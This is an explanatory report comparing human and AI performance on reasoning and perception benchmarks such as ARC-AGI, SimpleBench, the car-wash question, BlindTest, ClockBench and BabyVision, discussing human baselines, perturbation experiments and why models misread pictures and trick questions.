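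This time, the researchers excluded people who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. *ARC-AGI-3* says these participants had probably misunderstood the payment scheme, but they may have understood it and played accordingly. A game also counted as an attempt only if the player made more than 30 moves, so people who quit almost immediately did not lower the finishing rate. Both rules raise the reported average, whereas the five-second rule for ARC-AGI-2 lowered it.

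### The dispute over "humans score 100%"

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) compared people's 100% with frontier AI's 0.26%, but the two figures measure different things. The 100% means only that at least two people finished each game, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score.

Critics online objected that the rules guaranteed a high human score. ARC Prize had removed the games that people failed, and it calculated each level's human baseline only from people who finished that level. That group can be very small for a late level of a hard game. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so they alone set its baseline.

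OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, measured on the same scale as the models. This is plausible given that people finished 42% of the games they started, because players could get some credit for unfinished games but lost credit for extra moves.

ARC Prize originally used an even more demanding baseline, comparing models with the second-fastest person on each level. The score is the baseline number of actions divided by the model's, squared. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and a model takes 50. The model would score 25% against the second-fastest person, who took 25 actions, and 64% against the median person, who took 40. The median person would have scored only 39% under the original rule.

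In April 2026 ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-fastest person to the median. It explained that on at least one level, players could not know the best route at the start, so an unlucky early choice could rule out a good score. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall.

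ARC Prize said these changes raised the scores of both people and AI by about half a percentage point. Such a small effect makes sense for models that were scoring close to zero, but it is harder to explain for people, unless the second-fastest person and the median person usually took about the same number of actions.

ARC Prize stood by its claim that people can solve all of the games. It stressed that the players were members of the public, not selected for ability, and that five or more of them typically finished a game. Its own table broadly supports that last point, since 16 of the 25 public games had at least five finishers.

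In March 2026, every frontier model tested scored below 1%, far behind even the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average person. The choice of human baseline therefore doesn't explain the early failures of AI. OpenAI's estimate is for the easier public games, but this probably doesn't account for the whole difference. A more serious problem for the comparison is that the models lost their earlier reasoning between moves.

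### When models passed the average person and the panel

The date at which AI "reached human level" on these tests depends on the baseline.

| Test | Human baseline | Human score | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd worker, two attempts | 60.2% | Passed by December 2024 (early o3, 75.7%) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of the two selected testers | 98% | Passed by November 2026 (GPT-6.2, 98.5%) |
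| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, estimated from the chart | about 53% or lower | Passed by December 2025 (Poetiq's software, 54%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, launch post | 60% | Passed by February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel | 100% | Not reached by November 2026 (GPT-6.2, 95.8%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Average tester, public games | about 48% | Passed by September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% on hidden games, depending on the harness) |
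| ARC-AGI-3 | Median finisher on each level | 100% | Matched by December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% with the adapter) |

The average score is the right comparison for judging whether a model does better than a randomly chosen person working for modest pay. Chollet and colleagues describe o3's result in late 2024 as the first to pass the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1. It passed the average crowd worker's score but not those of the two selected testers. The crowd workers were tested on the public puzzles, which tend to be easier than the hidden ones o3 solved, so o3's lead over them was probably larger than the difference in scores.

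On ARC-AGI-2, a third-party system may have passed the 60% human average before Deep Think did. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, at $38.99 a puzzle, for a system that relied heavily on GPT-5.2. The next-best result on the leaderboard at the time was 54.2%, so the system was probably tested before Deep Think scored 84.6% in February. Models could already match the estimated human average cheaply. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% for $1.90 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had spent about $17 a puzzle on human participants, much of it to get them to attend.

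The panel's 100% means that at least some untrained people can solve each puzzle. A model that fails one has therefore missed something people can do, even if most of them would miss it too. GPT-6.2 still fell slightly short of the panel on ARC-AGI-2, although it scored far above the average person.

Neither baseline shows how a model compares with a capable person who tries hard at every puzzle. The two selected testers for ARC-AGI-1 come closest, but ARC-AGI-2 has no equivalent. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 study attempted an average of 33 of the 1,848 test grids each, so the study doesn't show what one determined person would score on the 120 semi-private puzzles.

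ARC-AGI-3 uses the median finisher as a baseline for efficiency, to show whether a model learns a game in as few moves as the people who managed to learn it. A model can score 100% even if it takes more moves than this baseline on a few levels, as long as it takes fewer on others, although ARC Prize says that 100% means the model matched or beat the baseline on every level.

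## Trick questions and everyday reasoning in words

Some tests that are easy for humans consist only of text, so models can't fail them by misreading a picture. Most ask a single short question, so memory matters little. The evidence comes from fixed sets of secret questions, experiments that change one detail of a question at a time, and mistakes that users noticed in commercial chatbots. By September 2026, the best models had caught up with the people tested on SimpleBench, the best-known secret set. But earlier that year, most models failed a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

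### SimpleBench

SimpleBench consists of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social behaviour and misleading wording. Ten of them are published on its site under *Try Yourself*. In one, Beth drops whole ice cubes into a frying pan. Four go in as the first minute begins, five more as the second begins, and an unstated number as the third begins. She adds none in the fourth minute. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying an egg. The question is how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

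The question looks like school algebra. If the average covers all four minutes, Beth added 20 cubes in total, 11 of them in the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the six options. The correct answer is 0 because the cubes have probably melted, according to the answer key in Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions*. The question doesn't mention heat, but a pan that is frying an egg must be hot.

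Other questions hide the important fact in different ways. In one, a juggler throws one ball a metre into the air and another two metres, then carefully climbs a tall ladder. Both balls are on the ground by the time she reaches the top. In another, Peter needs CPR and his friend Paul is the only person nearby, but the two have been texting about a childhood insult. The correct answer is that Paul will definitely help.

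One SimpleBench question alters a famous puzzle in which two sisters, one truthful and one a liar, know which of two paths leads to treasure. The usual solution is to ask either sister what the other would say, then take the opposite path. In SimpleBench's version both sisters lie, so you can ask either one which path is right and take the opposite path. The usual question would also work, but the instructions require the shorter question if two work, so a model that recognises the puzzle and gives the usual answer gets it wrong.

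According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answered every question five times, and its score is the average. The standard prompt told the model to think step by step and described it as always picking "the most realistic answer", which is a hint that the obvious calculation may be a trap. The SimpleBench team also tried a prompt written specially for the test, but it improved scores only slightly.

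### How models caught up

Random guessing would score 16.7%. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 17.8% and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A model can score below chance because the wrong options include the answers a conventional approach would give. The table shows how far the leading scores rose.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
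| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Average of nine people | 83.7% |

The scores up to November 2025 come from the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko later reported that Fable 5 had taken first place, 2.3 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 was 2.9 points above the human average, GPT-6 Astra Pro was 2.8 above, and GPT-6 Astra was 0.1 below, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), an article by the web browser company Tabbit. The SimpleBench site's claim that people outperform every tested model dates from when Fable 5 led with 81.9%.

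Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is too small to show that it is better at these questions than the people were. The nine participants answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error on their 83.7% score would be about five points either way, and differences between people make it wider. Fable 5's 81.9% in June was therefore already close enough to count as a tie. The participants were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they may not represent people in general.

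The human figure has also changed. An early version of the SimpleBench site said that English speakers, including bright high-school pupils, could score over 90%, while frontier models scored less than 50%. The 90% figure was a claim about what people can achieve, whereas 83.7% is an average, so a careful person might still beat Fable 5.1.

Reasoning models did not immediately do better. In 2024, o1-preview scored almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a base model that got 41.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with extended reasoning and 44.9% without it. This difference may be small partly because the standard prompt made base models write out some reasoning too. DeepSeek's models show a larger gain, from 18.9% for V3 to 30.9% for R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

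Model size also seems to have mattered. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that was strong at mathematics, scored 22.8% at high effort, while GPT-4.5, a very large base model, scored 34.5%. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in taking the pan's heat into account, since a long calculation about ice cubes does not help a model that leaves the heat out.

### Changing one detail of a question

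A score on a fixed set of questions doesn't show whether the model worked out its answers or recalled the answers to similar questions. Researchers can test which it did by altering a question in ways that should make no difference to someone who understands it.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) uses this question: "Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In general, it is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, regardless of how many brothers she has.

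Changing the numbers can help show how a model reaches its answer. If Alice has four sisters instead, a model that had memorised the answer to the first version would still answer seven. One that simply repeats the number of sisters would answer four, having answered six before. A model that counts Alice herself would get both versions right, but so would one that had learned to always add one in questions of this type.

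GPT-4o, the best model in the first round of tests, answered correctly about 65% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus about 43%. A model's success rate could vary widely between versions of the question that differed only in their numbers. Models did much better on simpler questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has. They could therefore evidently read the sentences and add small numbers, but they were unreliable at looking at the family from the brother's position.

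*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied the method to school mathematics. They started from GSM8K, a public set of word problems that models might have seen in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This produced 50 tests of 100 questions, and each question required the same steps as the original problem.

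Models did fairly well when the names in a problem changed but less well when the numbers changed, and most scored somewhat lower than on the original problems. The researchers took this as a sign that models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

Chance accounts for some of the variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Across 50 such tests, scores between 72% and 88% would not be surprising. The score on the 100 original problems is just as uncertain, so a drop of two or three points means little. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a lower score might reflect mistakes in multiplication.

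In a further experiment, GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Accuracy dropped by too much to attribute to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

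The extra clause lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, had the largest drop, about 65 points. The accuracy of o1-preview, a reasoning model, fell by 17.5 points.

These drops show that models used information they should have ignored, but they don't show that people would have done better, because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give people the altered problems. A pupil might also leave out the small kiwis, since every number in a school problem is normally there for a reason. The drops also varied too much between models to reflect a fixed limit on language models in general. Two years later, Kelly and colleagues found that frontier models still gave the familiar answer to altered riddles, but only occasionally.

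### Why letters are hard to count

Users found other weaknesses without running experiments. In the best-known case, chatbots that could write essays and computer programs miscounted the r's in "strawberry". The main reason is tokenisation, which splits text into tokens before the model receives it.

A program called a tokeniser has a fixed list of tokens, mostly common words and parts of words. It might divide "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", then replace each piece with its number in the list, say 12, 305 and 871. The model receives only these numbers. The number 871 doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's, just as the numeral 7 doesn't show that "seven" contains two e's.

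The model can still learn how words are spelled, because its training text includes dictionaries, spelling lessons and words written out letter by letter. But it has to recall the spelling, whereas a person can look at the word. Counting is easier if the model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", because the tokeniser will usually give each letter its own token. The model can then go through the letters one at a time and find three r's. A reasoning model can do this before it answers, so allowing more reasoning may remove the error without a change to the tokeniser.

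Tokenisation therefore makes letter counting a poor test of general reasoning. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" has trouble with the form in which it receives text, and its mistake is weak evidence about whether it understands what a strawberry is.

In August 2025, users reported that the new GPT-5 miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and wrongly compared 9.11 with 9.9. *Preguntas trampa para «ir a pillar» a los LLM* (Alvy, 2025), a list of trick questions on a Spanish technology blog, includes both, but Alvy noted that GPT-5 answered them correctly when Alvy tried it. The comparison error may have a different cause from the miscount. Models will have read plenty of text in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, such as software version numbers and section numbers.

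### Walking to the car wash

The failure that spread most widely in 2026 involved a question about a car wash. A Mastodon user called Kevin told ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, but the sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Tokenisation cannot explain this mistake. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News.

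Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, then tested the question more systematically. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that 42 of the 53 models chose to walk when asked once. Opper asked each model ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
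| 0 | 33 |

The five models that were always right were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, yet it did better than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times. Success on this one question is evidently not closely related to general ability.

Reasoning helped at least one model, Grok 4.1, which was right eight times with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking, also a reasoning model, was right only twice. Wunderlich used each company's default settings, so some models that can reason at length may have done little or no reasoning.

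The models' explanations were often stranger than their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving in the single run, but only because it argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

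People found the question harder than many had assumed. Rapidata, a company that runs large surveys, put it to 10,000 people with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well. Some of the people who chose to walk probably answered without much thought. Others may have imagined that the car was already at the car wash, or that they were only going to ask about prices. The question is still easy in that most people get it right, but more than a quarter of people made the same mistake as the models that got it wrong.

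### What pulls the answer towards walking

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the error to salience bias, meaning that the stated distance, "50 metres", outweighs the unstated requirement that the car be at the car wash. The error also fits the missing-data explanation, because people usually walk 50 metres, and text about short trips rarely needs to mention that a car must be present to be washed.

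*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested the idea by altering parts of the question, much as *GSM-Symbolic* had done with school mathematics. The researchers made seven models answer immediately after the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question. On average, "walk" was about nine times as likely as "drive" for the least confident of the six, and about a million times as likely for the most confident.

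Removing or contradicting the distance made every model more likely to choose driving. Changing the goal, which is what makes the car necessary, had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. The distance therefore influenced the models' answers more than the reason for the trip did.

The researchers also varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, to which walking a short way makes sense. A model that applied the requirement would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance, so a graph of its preference against distance would be flat. None of the seven models' graphs was flat. For both destinations, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar S-shaped curve, but the curve for the car wash was lower.

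Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores walking 100 metres to a coffee shop at +8, where positive scores favour walking, and subtracts 5 if the errand requires the car. Walking the same distance to a car wash then scores +3, so the model still recommends walking. At a kilometre, the coffee shop might score only +2, which puts the car wash at −3, and the model recommends driving. It gets the longer trip right, but it treats the need for the car as one consideration among several, when that need should settle the matter at any distance.

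Because the models had to answer at once, the experiment measured their first reaction, not what they might conclude after reasoning. The method also affects the results for individual models. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving in this experiment, and it did so in all six wordings, but it was right only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test.

The text around the question can have an even larger effect. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* began when an interview-coaching product unexpectedly answered "drive". The product's instructions included STAR, a method for structuring interview answers by situation, task, action and result. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the STAR instructions alone and then within two longer prompts like those used in commercial products.

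With STAR alone, the model was right in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With one of the longer prompts it was right in six of 20 trials, and with the other in none. STAR may help because it makes the model state the task, washing the car, before it recommends an action. Only two of the six right answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, and five other responses to the same prompt mentioned this but didn't recommend driving. Counting right answers alone would have missed both kinds of mismatch between reasoning and recommendation.

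### What a viral failure can show

A genuine screenshot of a chatbot's mistake shows that the model can make that mistake, but not how often. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word once in 10,000 tries. If a million people ask, about 100 will see an error, and a few will post it. Almost nobody will post a correct answer. A model that is nearly always wrong could produce the same screenshots.

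Screenshots of a failure from several people are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly in seven of ten tries. If four people each ask a model with that success rate once, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them will see it fail. Opper's single-run test also predicted individual models' later results poorly. Sonar answered correctly in that test but failed all ten later tries, while GLM-4.7 failed at first but then answered correctly in six of ten.

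Users also seldom know the exact setup they are testing. A chatbot's developer normally adds instructions that the user cannot see, and the STAR experiments show that such instructions can raise the same model's score from 0% to 100%. The developer may also send different users to different models or allow different amounts of reasoning. When one person reports a failure and another gets the right answer, as happened with "blueberry", both reports may therefore be accurate.

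The disappearance of an error is equally hard to interpret. The model may have become better at noticing unstated requirements, or its developer may have trained it on a widely shared question. Deliberate training would take little effort, since one person could write hundreds of versions of the car-wash question in a day. It could also happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the internet, where thousands of posts explain the right answer.

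Some models can look up the answer. In a later poll by Opper, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and explained that the "AI car wash test" catches models that fixate on distance. It had found descriptions of the test, so its correct answer is weak evidence of how it would handle a similar question that nobody had written about. The error also persisted in another Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, in which 22 of 35 models chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model, was among those that chose to walk.

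New questions with the same structure would help distinguish general improvement from targeted training. A tester might ask whether to walk or sail to a boatyard 50 metres away to have a boat repaired. A model that had only learned to answer "drive" to questions about car washes might fail this question. The tester might also include trips for which walking is correct, such as going to the boatyard to pay a bill, because a model that had learned to reject walking for every short trip would fail those.

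## Simple seeing and spatial reasoning

The best models have more trouble with pictures than with words. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, which extra reasoning did little to prevent. Other researchers have studied such errors using simple pictures, such as two circles or a clock face, that require almost nothing except eyesight. Models have improved greatly on some of these tests, but in September 2026 the best model on a clock-reading test was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with nine-tenths for people.

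### Lines, circles and letters

A model can do well on questions about pictures without seeing them clearly. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, without receiving the pictures. In 2024 researchers began building tests that were harder to pass this way. On one of these, BLINK, people scored 95.7%, well above the leading models of the time.

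*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test, BlindTest. The researchers drew thousands of pictures of lines, circles and squares for it, so no model could have found the answers on the internet. BlindTest has seven tasks, one of which uses two shapes. The table shows how four leading models did, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

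| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count squares nested inside one another | 25% | 75% | 92% |
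| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the paths between two stations on a simple map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

Claude 3 Sonnet counted the pentagons correctly in only 2% of pictures. Random guessing would have scored far higher, so the model was making the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not test anyone. People would probably score close to that when counting five circles, but some pictures are harder. In the two-circle task, the gap between the circles can be as small as a twentieth of their diameter, and some pairs touch at a single point.

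Much of the difficulty came from shapes being crowded together. GPT-4o did very well on opticians' charts, where each letter stands alone, and spreading the shapes out raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles by 63 percentage points. Reasoning did not produce a similar gain. The better of two early reasoning models scored 71.6% overall, about the same as comparable models that answered directly.

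### How a picture reaches the language model

A language model works on tokens, so software has to turn a picture into something similar. Many open vision-language models do this in four steps:

1. Software resizes the picture, for example to 336 by 336 pixels, and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total.
2. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each. A neural network called the vision encoder turns these 588 values into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the patch's place in the picture.
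3. The encoder combines information from different patches. The vector for a patch of brown fur may then also reflect the fact that the fur belongs to a dog.
4. A projection layer converts the vectors into the form that the language model uses for tokens. The language model receives them together with the question and writes an answer.

Models can lose fine detail when images are shrunk before processing. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 336 merges each block of about 12 by 12 pixels into one, which may erase a thin clock hand. Many newer models avoid this by processing a large picture in several pieces.

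The encoder can also lose exact positions. It has the position of each patch, but the patch's vector has to record where things are inside the patch. If a clock's hour hand is 50 pixels long, its tip moves about 26 pixels in an hour but only two pixels in five minutes, so the tip often stays within a single patch when the time changes slightly.

To count objects, a model must determine which patches belong to the same object. One coffee mug may cover dozens of patches, and a single patch may contain the edges of two mugs. The vectors contain the number of mugs only if the encoder has computed it, and the encoder processes the image without access to the question that calls for a count.

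In this design, the encoder finishes processing the image before the language model processes the question, so the image vectors are the same whatever the question is. A person asked to name the circled letter in a word can look at the circle again. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest because they suspected that encoding the image without the question would cause failures.

They also investigated where the information was lost, using two small open models. They trained linear probes, simple programs that predict an answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoder's vectors. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time about whether circles overlapped and how often lines crossed, so the encoders had kept the necessary detail and the language models had failed to use it. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on exactly these questions, and the result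 covers only two of the tasks.

### Pictures that look alike to the encoder

In other cases, the encoder itself loses the difference. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) examined CLIP, the ready-made encoder that most open vision-language models used at the time. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions. The caption "a dog on a lawn" is true whether the dog faces left or right, so this training does little to make an encoder record the direction.

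The researchers searched for pairs of pictures that had very similar CLIP vectors but clearly different vectors from DINOv2, an encoder that learns from pictures without captions. They then looked at each pair and wrote a question about what differed. For a pair like the one with the dog, the question would be which way the dog is facing.

A model got credit only if it answered the question correctly for both pictures. With two possible answers, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that cannot tell the pictures apart, and so gives the same answer to both, scores zero. Every model tested had trouble with these simple questions, including GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time.

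The test uses pairs chosen because CLIP confused them, so it shows that such blind spots exist but not how often they matter in ordinary pictures. The results also fit the evidence from the linear probes, since an encoder can preserve the gap between two circles and still lose the direction a dog is facing. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the encoder or the language model caused the error.

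### Which feature belongs to which object

A model can also detect every feature in a picture but attach some to the wrong objects. For example, the list "red, blue, square, circle" correctly describes a picture of a red square and a blue circle, but it describes a blue square and a red circle equally well. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this difficulty in matching features to objects the binding problem.

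Dividing the picture into patches helps with binding, because a patch that contains red also contains part of the square. It helps less when objects touch or overlap, since one patch may then contain parts of both.

In BlindTest's circled-letter task, models had trouble saying which letter a red circle was around, although they could perfectly read the word and identify the circle when it was alone. This looks like a binding failure, but a model with blurred vision would make the same mistake because the neighbouring letters are so close. A purer test of binding would place the objects far apart and change only which colour goes with which shape.

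### Reading clocks

Reading an analogue clock requires several of these skills at once, because the reader has to find two thin hands, tell them apart, judge their angles and combine the results. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of clock reading. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Safar gave 180 clock faces to five people and 11 models. The people were right 89.1% of the time and the best model 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. These medians presumably cover only the wrong answers, since people read most clocks correctly.

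The clocks were harder than those in some earlier tests. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions a Chinese study from about a year before, in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a mix of clocks and gauges.

Scores on ClockBench then rose quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1% for the top model. Illingworth reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort had reached 66.7% by mid-September 2026, compared with 90.7% for humans after reruns of the test. The gap had shrunk from 76 percentage points to 24 in a year.

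The errors may come partly from how models read pointers. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels around the edge, but did much worse when the tip stopped short and they had to imagine the line continuing. The hour hand usually stops short of the numerals. This fits the typical error of an hour, because a model that reads the minute hand correctly but thinks the hour hand points to the next numeral will be wrong by exactly an hour.

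Training data is another likely cause. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) think that models have seen too few clocks showing different times. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and image generators have learned to draw clocks the same way. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks without specifying a time. All three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for three specific times, they got all three right in only 34% of pictures.

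Drawing a clock is a different task from reading one, so this is only indirect evidence about vision-language models, but it does show how skewed the photographs are. If missing data is the main problem, developers can fix it easily, because a short program can draw millions of labelled clocks. Illingworth believes this is why scores rose so fast once there was a benchmark. A model trained this way might still fail on unfamiliar designs. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on clocks and then tested it on different kinds of clock face, to see whether it had learned to tell the time or only the patterns in its training pictures. They concluded that models were making progress but still had trouble generalising.

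On an older leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, two reasoning models scored lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. The version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the reasoning version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1%. The versions in each pair also differ in their training, so reasoning may not have caused the lower scores. GPT-5.6 Sol later took first place at maximum effort, so extended reasoning doesn't prevent a model from reading clocks.

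### Puzzles for children

BabyVision, the test by Chen and colleagues, covers a wider range of visual skills. Its 388 questions, of 22 types, draw on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the odd picture out, matching an object to its shadow, following a line through a tangle, and imagining a solid shape from another side.

In January 2026, adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. The next-best model scored about 15 percentage points lower. In a pilot study with children, Gemini 3 Pro was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The table shows four types of question.

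| Question type | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count clusters | 89% | 67% | 44% | 24% |
| Find the shadow | 100% | 54% | 22% | 3% |
| Find the same picture | 80% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Connect the lines | 90% | 13% | 32% | 9% |

The paper describes these as tasks that even three-year-olds can do effortlessly. That seems exaggerated, since adults got a fifth of the "find the same" questions wrong. Each type has only about 18 questions on average, so the percentages for individual types are rough, but the overall difference between adults and models is much too large to be due to chance.

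Models did worst on questions about tracking and spatial perception. When two curves crossed, models often followed the wrong one after the crossing. This is a version of the binding problem, because the model has to keep track of which curve is which along their whole length. Models also often could not work out how a solid shape would look after it moved or turned. These spatial questions resemble mental rotation tests, in which a person decides whether two drawings show the same object from different angles.

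Chen and colleagues think models struggle partly because they have to put the solution into words. A child can follow a tangled line with a finger, but a model that reasons in text has to describe the line's course, and a description such as "curves left, then down" fits many lines. The tracking questions use still pictures, so they do not test whether a model can follow moving objects.

Models have since matched people on at least one spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws the floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586, where 0 is a random plan and 1 is a perfect one. The agent has to recognise the same doorway from two rooms and combine many views into one layout, which seems harder than most of BabyVision. But people are far from perfect at this task too, so the result is weak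 evidence about whether models can now do the tasks that people find effortless. BabyVision's scores come from models of late 2025, several generations older than Gemini 4.

### The same puzzle as a picture and as text

Giving a model the same grid puzzle both as a picture and as rows of numbers helps to separate misreading from bad reasoning.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models this way in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". The models attempted each of the 480 test grids once in each form. People had earlier solved the same puzzles as pictures. All the models in the table used medium reasoning effort.

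| | Text | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

The models could evidently solve most of these puzzles, but they almost never did so from a picture. They often got even the number of rows and columns wrong.

The drop makes the models' perception look worse than it was, because every cell has to be right. A model that got each cell of a 10-by-10 grid right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 100 cells right in only about 5% of grids.

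The models often understood a puzzle's rule but failed to apply it cell by cell. Each model had to explain the rule in words as well as give the output grid. Working from pictures with Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced only 29.2% of the outputs correctly. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% of the outputs right.

In a second experiment, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested separately how well models find a puzzle's rule and how well they apply it. With the test grid given as text, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% of the puzzles when it had found the rule from text and 45.5% when it had found it from pictures. When it applied the same rules found from pictures to test grids shown as pictures, its score fell to 25.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

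Models can misread a grid whether it is given as a picture or as text. In a picture, the model may misread a cell as its neighbour. Text lists the grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be dozens of tokens apart. To find a vertical line that would be obvious in a picture, the model has to detect that the same number recurs at regular intervals in the text.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated each puzzle as turning one image into another and trained a standard vision network only on ARC data. With test-time training, the network solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, close to the average of the crowd workers described earlier. The poor results of vision-language models on pictures of grids therefore come from how those models are built and trained, not from a limit on how precisely a network can work with images.

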